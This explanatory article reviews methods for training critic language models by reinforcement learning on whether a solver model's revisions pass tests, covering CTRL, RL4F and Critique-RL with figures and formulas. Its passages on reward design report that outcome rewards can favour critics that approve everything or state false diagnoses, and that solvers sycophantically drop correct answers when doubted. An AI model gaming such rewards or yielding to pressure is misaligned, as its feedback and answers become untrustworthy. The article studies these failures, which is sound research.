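# Training critic models by whether their feedback helps another model improve

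## What is a critic model, and what does it mean for its feedback to help?

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's work and writes feedback on it. The other model, the solver, then tries again using the feedback. Researchers have built critics for program code, mathematical word problems, summaries, web research and customer-service dialogues. Since 2023, some have trained critics by reinforcement learning, rewarding them according to whether the solver does better after reading the feedback, rather than how well the feedback is written. "Helping" needs a careful definition because feedback can also make correct work wrong.

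*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. The solver's first attempt checks whether each number has the same parity as its index, so it also requires even numbers at the even indices. For the list [3, 1, 5], the right answer is True, because the only odd index, 1, holds the number 1. The attempt returns False because index 0 holds a 3. The critic identifies this mistake, suggests testing only the numbers at odd indices, and ends with the judgement "Incorrect". A solver that follows the suggestion drops the condition on even indices, and the function then returns True.

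The critique is everything the critic writes, the verdict is its judgement of whether the solver's attempt is right, and the revision is the solver's new attempt. Papers also call the solver a generator, actor, student, executor or base model. Critique and revision can repeat several times. In Xie and colleagues' system, they stop once the verdict is "Correct", so a bug stays in place if the critic misses it, and the solver is asked to change correct code if the verdict is wrongly "Incorrect".

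In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished output will eventually earn. This value network outputs a number that the training algorithm uses to assign credit, and no solver reads it. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of critic, a copy of the language model with an extra output layer, fitted to intermediate states paired with the final reward. One project can use both kinds. Xie and colleagues first trained their feedback-writing critic with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that relies on a value network, but dropped PPO because the value network's estimates of critique quality were too noisy.

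This field often uses two ways of training a language model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example texts and adjust the model's parameters to make those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, a program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable. Developers then need a way to score texts but don't have to write example answers.

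Most of these critics train against a frozen solver, one whose parameters stay fixed throughout. One reason is that developers can often reach a large commercial model only through its text interface. Freezing the solver also makes the results easier to interpret, because any improvement during training comes from the critiques.

### Counting what a critique does

Suppose a solver attempts a set of problems, reads a critique of each attempt and revises. A problem can be right both times, wrong both times, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong. The correction rate is the share of all problems that go from wrong to right. The regression rate is the share of all problems that go from right to wrong. Problems that stay right count equally before and after, and problems that stay wrong count in neither total, which leaves an exact identity:

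**final accuracy = initial accuracy + correction rate − regression rate**

Xie and colleagues measured all four quantities for untrained self-critique, in which one model, without any special training for the purpose, plays both solver and critic. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, solved 7.88% of the problems in CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks, at its first attempt. After self-critique it had corrected 2.30% and spoiled 1.82%, and 7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36%. The same model on two other coding benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on all three, gave these figures:

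| Solver and critic | Benchmark | Before (%) | Corrections | Regressions | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.88 | +2.30 | −1.82 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | +2.50 | −0.89 | 32.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.83 | +3.49 | −3.49 | 77.83 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61 | +2.30 | −1.94 | 20.97 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | +2.68 | −0.18 | 34.82 |
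| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67 | +1.01 | −1.27 | 77.41 |

The MBPP+ row for Qwen2.5-Coder shows why final accuracy alone is a poor measure. Self-critique left accuracy unchanged there because it fixed as many solutions as it broke, about 7% of the problems in total. Even the half-point gain on CodeContests may come partly from the set-up, since Xie and colleagues sampled first attempts with some randomness but had the solver write its revisions deterministically.

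Some papers report conditional rates instead: the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs and the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes out how they relate to accuracy. If A is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of right answers spoiled, then

**change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h**

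Revision therefore raises accuracy only if r/h exceeds A/(1 − A). If the solver is right half the time, repair only has to be more likely than damage (r > h), but if it is right 90% of the time, r must be more than nine times h.

Two of Zhang's cases show that the effect of revision depends on a model's starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, revising its own answers on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, on the reading-comprehension benchmark BoolQ, also repaired 35.0% but spoiled only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started at about 17% and had many wrong answers to repair, while the larger started at about 89%.

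When Qwen2.5-Coder critiqued and revised its own programs on CodeContests, it fixed about 2.5% of the wrong ones and broke about 23% of the correct ones. Accuracy still rose, but only because 92% of the programs were wrong to start with. At the same two rates, a solver that started at 50% accuracy would have dropped about ten percentage points.

### Why untrained critics are weak

Xie and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Coder the results of running its code against the test cases and had it reason about them in its critique. Accuracy rose to 11.76%, with corrections at 3.88% and no regressions. When the solver received the raw test results without a critique, accuracy reached only 8.97%. So the model could give useful advice when shown how the code failed, but it was poor at finding failures by reading the code. Part of the benefit is trivial, since the test results also identify programs that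 need no changes. Their trained critic later reached the same 11.76% without seeing any test results.

More rounds of untrained self-critique did not reliably help. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder's score had risen slightly further on CodeContests, to 9.21%, but its scores on LiveCodeBench (29.64%) and MBPP+ (76.03%) were lower than on its first attempts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes get worse. Zhang's survey of 29 open-weight models finds this pattern still common in 2026, though far from universal. A second pass without new information lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to reconsider with 11 models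 on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The more forceful demands for a change added more regressions than corrections. These counts are somewhat rough because the models did not all run under the same settings and some reached their token limit before they finished reasoning.

But the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too strong for current models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that, pooled across models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, where finding a solution is hard but checking a proposed one is easy. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors there on average, and it never turned right answers wrong on more than 2.1% of problems. That regression rate was higher on harder reasoning and expert-knowledge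 questions. The maximum came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which corrected its answers to 12.75% of one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems but turned right answers wrong on 13.25%. Stav and colleagues did not test code writing or compare self-correction with using the same computation for extra independent attempts. Still, their results fit the test-case experiment in showing that models revise well when they can check their answers well.

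Some of the damage does not depend on the critique's content. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave solvers stock remarks that challenged, questioned or affirmed an answer without adding subject knowledge. On a set of biology questions, Qwen3-max, a large model, changed 4.65% of its answers from wrong to right and 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B lost between half a point and 1.6 points on each of three science benchmarks. Xu and colleagues call the change from right to wrong "sycophancy". A critic for such a solver needs accurate verdicts as well as good advice, because expressing doubt can be enough to make the solver abandon a correct answer.

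### Two sources of training signal

Developers can train a critic on critique labels, which are critiques or ratings of critiques from people or a stronger model. The critic learns to imitate the critiques or to earn high ratings. Developers can also train the critic on the solver's next result. The critic writes a critique, the solver revises its answer, and a program checks the revision. The critic's reward, called an outcome reward, comes from this check, so nobody grades the critique itself.

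Imitation directly teaches a critic what a good critique looks like, and it works for tasks whose results no program can check. But a critique can resemble the training examples and still mislead the solver that reads it. An outcome reward measures how the critique affects the actual solver. It requires a checkable task and at least one extra solver run per critique, and it gives no direct incentive for the critique to be true, because any critique that raises the solver's success earns the reward.

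Some systems combine the two. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that pair text with images. Part of the reward depends on whether the critic scores correct answers high and wrong ones low. Another part depends on whether a frozen solver's answer improves when it revises using the critic's feedback. Feedback that leads to no visible improvement counts as neutral.

### From REFINER to the critics of 2026

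*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) describes an early critic trained to imitate example feedback on mathematical word problems, synthetic logic puzzles and short moral stories. Paul and colleagues created their own examples of bad reasoning with matching feedback. For the word problems, they took a correct equation, introduced an error by rule, such as a changed operator or number, and attached a template sentence that named the error. A critic with 220 million parameters then learned by supervised fine-tuning to produce that sentence from the incorrect equation. They also fine-tuned the solver to use such feedback.

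On SVAMP, a set of word problems, feedback from the trained critic raised a small solver's rate of correct equations from 34.1% to 47.2%. With perfect feedback the rate reached 66.0%, so errors in the critiques lowered the rate by nearly 19 points. The same critic raised the SVAMP accuracy of GPT-3.5, which Paul and colleagues did not fine-tune, from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% for Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises itself. When the researchers examined failures by hand, they found incomplete or partly wrong critiques, but also correct critiques after which the solver still wrote a wrong equation.

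*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a small critic by imitation, then by reinforcement learning based on how well a frozen GPT-3, more than 200 times its size, did with its critiques. When asked to sort words alphabetically, GPT-3 got 63.7% of the lists right by itself but only 38.9% with critiques from the imitation-trained critic. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the fall to their training data, whose program-generated errors did not match GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.1%, but the net benefit was slight, since the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" reached 65.9% without a critic.

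Xie and colleagues applied the approach to competitive programming in 2025, again with supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The survey of earlier methods in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) shows that work in 2026 took several directions. *Critique-RL* trains the critic's verdicts first and then its feedback. *Advisor Models* rewards a small advisor using only the task score of the frozen model it advises, and *AdviSD* (2026) supplements that kind of reward with targeted feedback on the advice. Other methods also train the solver. *ECHO* trains the critic alongside the agent, and *ICRL* trains one model in both roles.

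Polezhaev and colleagues' own critic, Caddie, advises agents partway through a multi-step task. It starts from an ordinary instruction-following model and learns without example critiques, using only whether the agent succeeds at the task as its training signal. *Steer, Don't Solve*, also from 2026, still uses imitation, training critics for coding agents on a teacher model's feedback and on preferences ranked by a judge.

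## How is a critic trained on another model's success?

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL, for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning, and later methods reuse its basic loop. One step of the reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The solver writes a program for a programming problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program and writes eight different critiques.
3. The solver reads each critique separately and revises its program, which makes eight revisions.
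4. A sandbox runs every revision against the problem's test cases. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes and 0 if it fails.
5. The training algorithm makes critiques that beat the average of the eight more probable, and the rest less probable.

Only the critic's parameters change in step 5. Later papers mostly alter the reward in step 4, for example by also rewarding accurate verdicts.

### The objective and its noisy gradient

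Call the problem x, the first attempt a, a critique c and a revision r. Q(c | x, a) is the probability that the critic writes c after reading the problem and the attempt. P(r | x, a, c) is the probability that the solver then writes r, and R(r) is 1 if r passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the chance of a correct revision:

**J = Σ(c) Q(c | x, a) × [ Σ(r) P(r | x, a, c) × R(r) ]**

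averaged over problems and first attempts. The outer sum runs over every critique the critic could write, and the inner sum over every revision the solver could write in response. The part in square brackets is the probability that critique c leads to a working program. Call it s(c).

The critic's parameters affect Q and nothing else, so training changes which critiques the critic writes and leaves the solver's response to any given critique as it was. The gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is

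**gradient of J = average over sampled critiques of s(c) × ∇ log Q(c | x, a)**

where ∇ log Q(c | x, a) is the direction that makes critique c more probable. The solver appears only through s(c), which is why the method works even on a solver that developers can reach only by sending it text.

Computing s(c) exactly is infeasible because it would mean running through all possible revisions, so the algorithm uses the result of a single revision, 0 or 1, which makes the gradient noisy. Suppose half of a critic's critiques are good and lead to a working program 30% of the time, while the other half are poor and do so 10% of the time. If one good critique and one poor one each get a single revision, they get the same result in 66% of cases, the good one scores higher in 27%, and the poor one scores higher in 7%. So about a fifth of the comparisons that aren't ties push the critic in the wrong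 direction. In this example the reward has a variance of 0.16, of which only 0.01 comes from the difference between good and poor critiques and 0.15 comes from chance in the revision.

Developers can reduce the effect of luck by running the solver several times on the same critique and averaging the results. The reward in Caddie, Polezhaev and colleagues' method, allows for this. With four runs per critique, the 0.15 in the example would fall to about 0.04, but running the solver would take four times as much compute. In most of their experiments, Polezhaev and colleagues instead used one run per critique and sampled 16 critiques at a time.

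Problems also differ in difficulty. If the solver would fix its program after almost any critique, a reward of 1 is weak evidence that the critique was good. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward expected for that problem, and reinforce only critiques whose reward exceeds it.

### Why CTRL dropped the value network

PPO takes its baseline from its value network, whose estimates proved too noisy for CTRL. Xie and colleagues attribute the noise to the fact that a critique's success depends on its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness, which also depend on one another. This makes it hard for the network to learn which part of the text earned the reward. The reward is also hard to predict because it depends on a program that the solver has not yet written when the critique ends.

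*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two more general reasons for doing without a value network. The network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. And a language model usually receives its reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to train the value network to be accurate at every token.

GRPO replaces the value network with a comparison. The model produces a group of outputs for the same input, here several critiques of the same program, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The score that the algorithm gives to critique i, called its advantage, is

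**Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Take a group of eight critiques, three of which lead to a correct revision. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each of the three successful critiques gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the five failures gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

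| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. Under GRPO, the critic therefore learns only from problems where some of the eight succeed and others fail, whether because of the critiques or luck.

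The row with seven successes shows how training discourages regressions. Suppose the first attempt was already correct, and seven critiques leave it alone while the eighth leads the solver to break it. The eighth critique gets −2.65, a much stronger training signal than any of the other seven gets. The critic thus learns to leave correct work alone without being told which first attempts were correct.

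Two safeguards limit how far each update moves the critic. GRPO borrows the first from PPO. For each token of a critique, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the critic sampled it, and maximises

**min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )**

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token from a successful critique gains nothing from becoming more than 20% more probable than it was at sampling. The other safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. *DeepSeekMath* gives this penalty a weight of 0.04. Xie and colleagues used 0.001, which left their critic fairly free to change its way of writing.

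Every token of a critique receives the same advantage, so a success reinforces a false sentence as much as the advice that caused it. An example published by Xie and colleagues shows how this can matter. The problem describes a circle of numbers by stating whether each neighbouring pair is equal, and the program must decide whether such a circle can exist. The solver's program assigns values around the circle and finally checks that the last number agrees with the first. The trained critic correctly placed the fault at the point where the circle closes, but wrote that the final check "might fail". The check actually always passes, because the program overwrites the first number just before checking it, and so the program answers YES to every input. The critic's advice was still sound. It suggested using a data structure called union-find to group the positions that must be equal, then looking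 for unequal pairs inside one group. If the solver follows this advice and passes the tests, the inaccurate diagnosis gets the same reinforcement as the good suggestion.

### The warm start

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to begin with, and an untrained critic provides few. On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder's self-critique gave wrong programs a 2.5% chance of repair on average. If every wrong program had that chance, about 82% of groups of eight would contain no success. The true share would be higher because repairs concentrate on the easier problems.

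CTRL therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning on critiques that a model wrote with the test results in view. The procedure has four steps.

First, the solver writes one program per problem, and a sandbox runs it against the tests. Fixed templates then turn the outcome into a hint. If the program passes every test, the hint is that it is correct and that the feedback should be short and positive. If it passes none, the hint is to ask the solver to start over. If it passes some, the hint includes an input with the expected and actual output. If it crashes, the hint includes the error and the code that raised it.

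Next, Qwen2.5-Coder writes a critique from the problem, the program and the hint. Xie and colleagues prompt the model to reason from the hint without mentioning it, and they discard critiques that mention the hint anyway. Finally, they fine-tune the critic to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the program alone.

The hints are gone by this last step. The critic has to learn to write, from reading the code, what a better-informed critic wrote after seeing the code fail. No person writes or rates a critique at any point, though somebody did have to write the test cases. The table shows what the critic reads at each stage and what the tests are for:

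| Stage | The critic reads | Use of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the example critiques | Problem, program, hint | They produce the hint |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Problem, program | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Problem, program | They score the revision afterwards |
| Use after training | Problem, program | None |

The solver receives the problem, its own first program and the critique, which arrives as the next user message. It never receives test results. The critic's prompt forbids it from giving a solution directly.

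A warm start isn't always necessary. Polezhaev and colleagues did without one, and this likely worked in part because their solver succeeded far more often at the outset. With an untrained critic, it correctly answered about 23% of the questions in one of their main test sets, so a group of 16 critiques would usually contain some successes. They also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples new ones until the batch is full. This keeps uninformative groups from diluting an update, but the solver runs that produced them still used computation.

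### CTRL's set-up and results

Xie and colleagues took their training problems from TACO, a collection of programming problems with tests. They removed malformed problems, duplicates and 47 problems that also appear in their test benchmarks, which left 18,820. The critic and the solver both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters.

They chose that size after a trial with untrained critics that could see test results. Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) each criticised programs written by all three. The largest critic raised the largest solver's CodeContests score by 50% in relative terms, while the smallest critic lowered the smallest solver's score by a third. The results give little support to Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a critic weaker than its solver typically does harm. Of the three pairings with a weaker critic,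 one lowered the score by 9%, one left it unchanged, and one, the 14-billion critic with the 32-billion solver, raised it by 30%. All these percentages are rough because each pairing solved so few problems.

The main results on CodeContests, all with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the solver and averaged over five runs, were:

| Critic | Rounds | Corrections (%) | Regressions (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
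| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.88 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1 | about 3.5 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5 | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 5 | 7.03 | 2.42 | 12.48 |

(The correction rate after supervised fine-tuning follows from the other figures by the identity for final accuracy.)

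The supervised critic did no better overall than the untrained one. It led to more corrections but also to more regressions, with about 38% of the initially correct programs becoming incorrect. This is a poor result, given that the example critiques it was trained to imitate had raised the same solver to 11.76%. Those critiques were written with the test results in view, and the critic probably did worse because it lacked that evidence. When it imitates their confidence without knowing whether a program failed, it will sometimes describe failures that don't exist. The supervised training may still have helped as a warm start, since the higher correction rate means fewer groups without a single success.

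Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, about 1.2 from additional corrections and 2.2 from fewer regressions. GPT-4o as critic led to slightly more corrections in one round than the trained critic did, but it did worse overall because it broke more than twice as many correct programs. Much of what the trained critic learned in this case was therefore when to leave a program alone. In a separate test, its verdicts on GPT-4o's answers were right 64.3% of the time.

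Training used only single rounds of critique and revision, but accuracy kept rising over several rounds, reaching 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. The regression rate stayed at 0.85% throughout. The five-round result is about double a low starting accuracy, and Xie and colleagues' abstract reports it as a "106.1%" relative improvement. CodeContests has 165 test problems, so the reinforced critic leads to between five and six more solved problems per run than the supervised critic, and five rounds lead to about 14 more than the starting point.

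The effect was smaller on the other two coding benchmarks. One round with the trained critic raised the LiveCodeBench score from 30.54% to 33.21% and the MBPP+ score from 77.83% to 78.84%. Four more rounds changed the scores little, to 33.39% and 78.68%, whereas five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic lowered the MBPP+ score to 74.60%. Xie and colleagues also found that relative gains on CodeContests grew with problem difficulty. One round with the trained critic also raised GPT-4o's own CodeContests score from 20.61% to 23.03%.

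### What it costs

Training a critic this way requires many solver runs. Xie and colleagues sampled four first attempts for each of the 18,820 problems and eight critiques for each attempt, and went through the data twice. If they used every attempt in both passes, they sampled about 1.2 million critiques, each followed by a revision and a run of the tests. This may be why groups of critiques are small in this field. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, but those were final answers, which could be scored without running a second large solver.

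Using the critic also takes more computation. Five rounds add five critiques and five revisions to the first attempt, so comparing 16.24% with the 7.88% of a single attempt overstates the critic's benefit. A fairer comparison gives the solver the same computation for independent attempts. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in mathematics, using a critic they had also rewarded for accurate verdicts. They sampled K sequences of answer, critique and revision, and compared the most frequent final answer with the most frequent of 3K independent answers. The sequences with critiques scored higher. That result supports the general approach, but it comes from a different critic and from a subject where a majority vote is an easy way to choose among answers, which it is not in competitive programming.

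Programs revised with the trained critic's help were also slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of them timed out, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% of programs revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions. The trained critic did lead to larger changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between original and revised code was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique.

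Another of their published examples suggests a more specific cause. The task is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program counted each kind in one fast pass and added the totals, so it counted substrings that meet both conditions twice. For the string "01" with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. Subtracting the overlap would be a small fix. The critic noticed the overlap but recommended examining every substring with nested loops. That gives the right answer but is slow, since a string of 10,000 characters has about 50 million substrings. The reward is based on passing the tests and has no term for speed, so a slow method that finishes within the time limit gets the same reward as a fast one.

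### RL4F, the earlier form

RL4F, which Akyürek and colleagues built two years before CTRL, has the same structure. Its critic, T5-large, had 770 million parameters, while its solver, GPT-3, had 175 billion. For the supervised stage, the researchers used human-written critiques for two of their three tasks and generated 40,000 examples with a program for the third, alphabetical sorting.

They differed from Xie and colleagues mainly in the reward, because two of the tasks had no clear right answer. One was to summarise a passage in response to a question. The other, from a dataset called Interscript, was to repair a plan for an everyday activity such as riding a bus. For these tasks the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference text. For sorting, it was

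**R = 1 − (word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list)**

If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the solver leaves out "mug", its answer is one edit away from a four-word list, so the reward is 0.75. A graded reward lets the critic learn even when no revision is fully correct, so fewer groups or batches provide no training signal. On the other two tasks, though, the reward measures similarity to a reference text, so a good plan in different words scores low.

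RL4F used PPO with a value network, and Akyürek and colleagues report that PPO worked best in their early experiments. The contrast with CTRL may be due to the length of the critiques. RL4F's were at most 20 to 150 tokens long, depending on the task, while CTRL's could be up to 768, so a value network would have to divide the credit among many more tokens.

Reinforcement learning improved on the supervised critic in all three tasks. The figures below are ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words, for summaries and plans, and the share of perfectly sorted lists for sorting:

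| Source of feedback | Summaries | Plans | Sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer" | 54.3 | 15.8 | 65.9 |
| Supervised critic | 53.2 | 19.4 | 38.9 |
| RL4F | 55.1 | 22.1 | 66.1 |
| Correct or human-written critiques | 58.3 | 40.7 | 75.9 |

On plans, the trained critic closed only about an eighth of the gap between the supervised critic and human critiques. That gain is about twice the variation between runs of the supervised critic, so it is probably real. On summaries, the trained critic beat the fixed instruction by less than a point. Akyürek and colleagues also compared three critic sizes between 60 million and 770 million parameters on the planning task. Larger critics did better with reinforcement learning, but not with supervised training.

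The sample critiques show how reinforcement learning changed the feedback. One plan for riding the bus went straight from locking the front door to riding. The supervised critic wrote that you have to be in the house before you can get out, which is true but doesn't help fix the plan. After reinforcement learning, the critic pointed out that you have to be at the bus stop first. GPT-3 then added a walk to the bus stop, but put it after the ride. Training a critic this way depends on a solver that can carry out good advice, because a correct critique can go unrewarded when the solver makes a mistake in the revision.

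Akyürek and colleagues also looked for semantic drift, in which a model trained for a goal gradually stops writing normal language. They found little of it, and close to 100% of the critiques for sorting and planning were grammatical. But for summaries, the critic often repeated itself or made generic demands, such as saying that the answer "is wrong and should be fixed". The bare instruction "Improve the answer" did nearly as well as the trained critic on that task, so the reward did little to favor more specific critiques.

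### How much does reinforcement learning add?

CTRL and RL4F both show a supervised critic that helps little or even does harm, followed by a clear improvement from reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues compared the same ingredients on mathematics, where the picture is less dramatic. They trained critics for two solvers, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with several methods side by side. One was supervised fine-tuning. Another was STaR, in which the critic writes its own critiques and then trains by imitation on those that led to a correct revision. They also ran two earlier reinforcement learning methods, Retroformer, which uses PPO, and CTRL, which uses GRPO. The solver's accuracy after one revision was:

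| Method | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | AQuA, 3B | MATH, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | AQuA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.90 | 66.03 | 50.00 | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.24 | 69.14 | 46.46 | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 |
| STaR | 44.38 | 71.95 | 50.39 | 54.06 | 80.52 | 57.87 |
| Retroformer (PPO) | 44.54 | 70.51 | 51.18 | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 |
| CTRL (GRPO) | 46.14 | 70.58 | 53.54 | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 |

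On MATH, a set of competition problems, the supervised critic already accounts for most of the improvement. CTRL improves on it by about two points there and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on GSM8K. The added gain is small partly because Xi and colleagues had first fine-tuned the solvers to revise faithfully in response to critiques, which Xie and colleagues did not do. Xi and colleagues also filtered the supervised critic's examples by whether the solver's revision was correct, so their supervised baseline already contains some information about outcomes. They were testing CTRL as a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would have.

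GRPO scored higher than PPO in all six columns, by as little as 0.07 points and at most 2.4. PPO's value network evidently worked here but brought no advantage. STaR, which needs no reinforcement learning algorithm, beat CTRL in two of the six columns.

The exception is AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. There the supervised critics lowered both solvers' accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points, and STaR lowered the larger solver's accuracy even more. CTRL instead raised the solvers' accuracy by 3.5 and 1.6 points. The advantage over imitation was therefore largest where imitation had produced a harmful critic, as it was on RL4F's sorting task.

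## What exactly should the critic be rewarded for?

CTRL rewards any correct revision, even if the first attempt was already correct. Suppose a solver gets 66% of problems right. A critic that approves every attempt never finds an error, yet its average reward is 0.66. Another critic questions every attempt, and the solver then fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones. This critic's average reward is lower, at 0.34 × 0.3 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.63.

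Xi and colleagues saw a similar problem in early experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. They tried three rewards, each based on whether the answer was right before and after the critique:

- final correctness: 1 if the revision is right, otherwise 0
- change in correctness: +1 for wrong to right, −1 for right to wrong, otherwise 0
- weighted correction: 1 for wrong to right, 0.2 for right to right, otherwise 0

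The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. The solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. With weighted correction, the solver corrected more wrong answers but spoiled almost as many right ones as before. Under all three rewards, the critic became more accurate at judging one kind of attempt (right or wrong) and less accurate at judging the other.

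None of these rewards directly checks whether the critic's verdict is correct. A critic that approves a wrong solution gets the same reward as one that diagnoses the error correctly but whose solver fails to fix it. Across Xi and colleagues' six combinations of solver and benchmark, training with CTRL's reward made verdicts only 0.2 to 4 points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning had. The PPO-based method, Retroformer, made them less accurate in three of the six.

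### Critique-RL: verdicts first, then revisions

Xi and colleagues' own method, Critique-RL, has two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the attempt is accurate and 0 if not. This stage is cheap because the solver doesn't have to revise anything. In the second stage, the reward is

**R = (1 if the revision is right) + β × (1 if the verdict is accurate)**

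and a penalty keeps the critic close to its state at the end of the first stage. Xi and colleagues give β as 0.2 in their main set-up and 0.9 in an appendix. The difference matters, because at 0.2 an accurate verdict is worth a fifth of a successful revision and at 0.9 almost as much. Their sensitivity test covers only values from 0.88 to 0.92, so it doesn't settle which balance is best.

The table compares the results with those of CTRL's reward:

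| Solver and benchmark | Verdict accuracy, supervised (%) | Verdict accuracy, CTRL (%) | Verdict accuracy, Critique-RL (%) | Solver accuracy, CTRL (%) | Solver accuracy, Critique-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 66.51 | 69.29 | 82.80 | 46.14 | 48.60 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 76.34 | 76.71 | 87.44 | 70.58 | 75.89 |
| 3B, AQuA | 61.97 | 62.20 | 69.92 | 53.54 | 56.69 |
| 7B, MATH | 67.59 | 71.42 | 85.20 | 53.86 | 58.40 |
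| 7B, GSM8K | 79.42 | 83.44 | 90.43 | 81.35 | 87.72 |
| 7B, AQuA | 68.67 | 71.66 | 78.09 | 64.96 | 65.75 |

Critique-RL's verdicts were 6 to 14 points more accurate than CTRL's, while solver accuracy rose by only 1 to 6 points. An accurate verdict identifies which answers to change, but the solver still has to find correct replacements.

For the 3B solver, Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the training:

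| Training | MATH, solver (%) | MATH, verdicts (%) | AQuA, solver (%) | AQuA, verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Both, but no protection of verdicts in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

The clearest effect is in the last row, where the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on AQuA fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6% after a second stage that rewarded only the revision. That is about the level of the supervised critic. An outcome reward can therefore undo what a critic has learned about telling right answers from wrong ones. The order of the stages seems less important. Training with the combined reward from the start lowered the MATH score by one point, even though that critic probably had half as many training steps.

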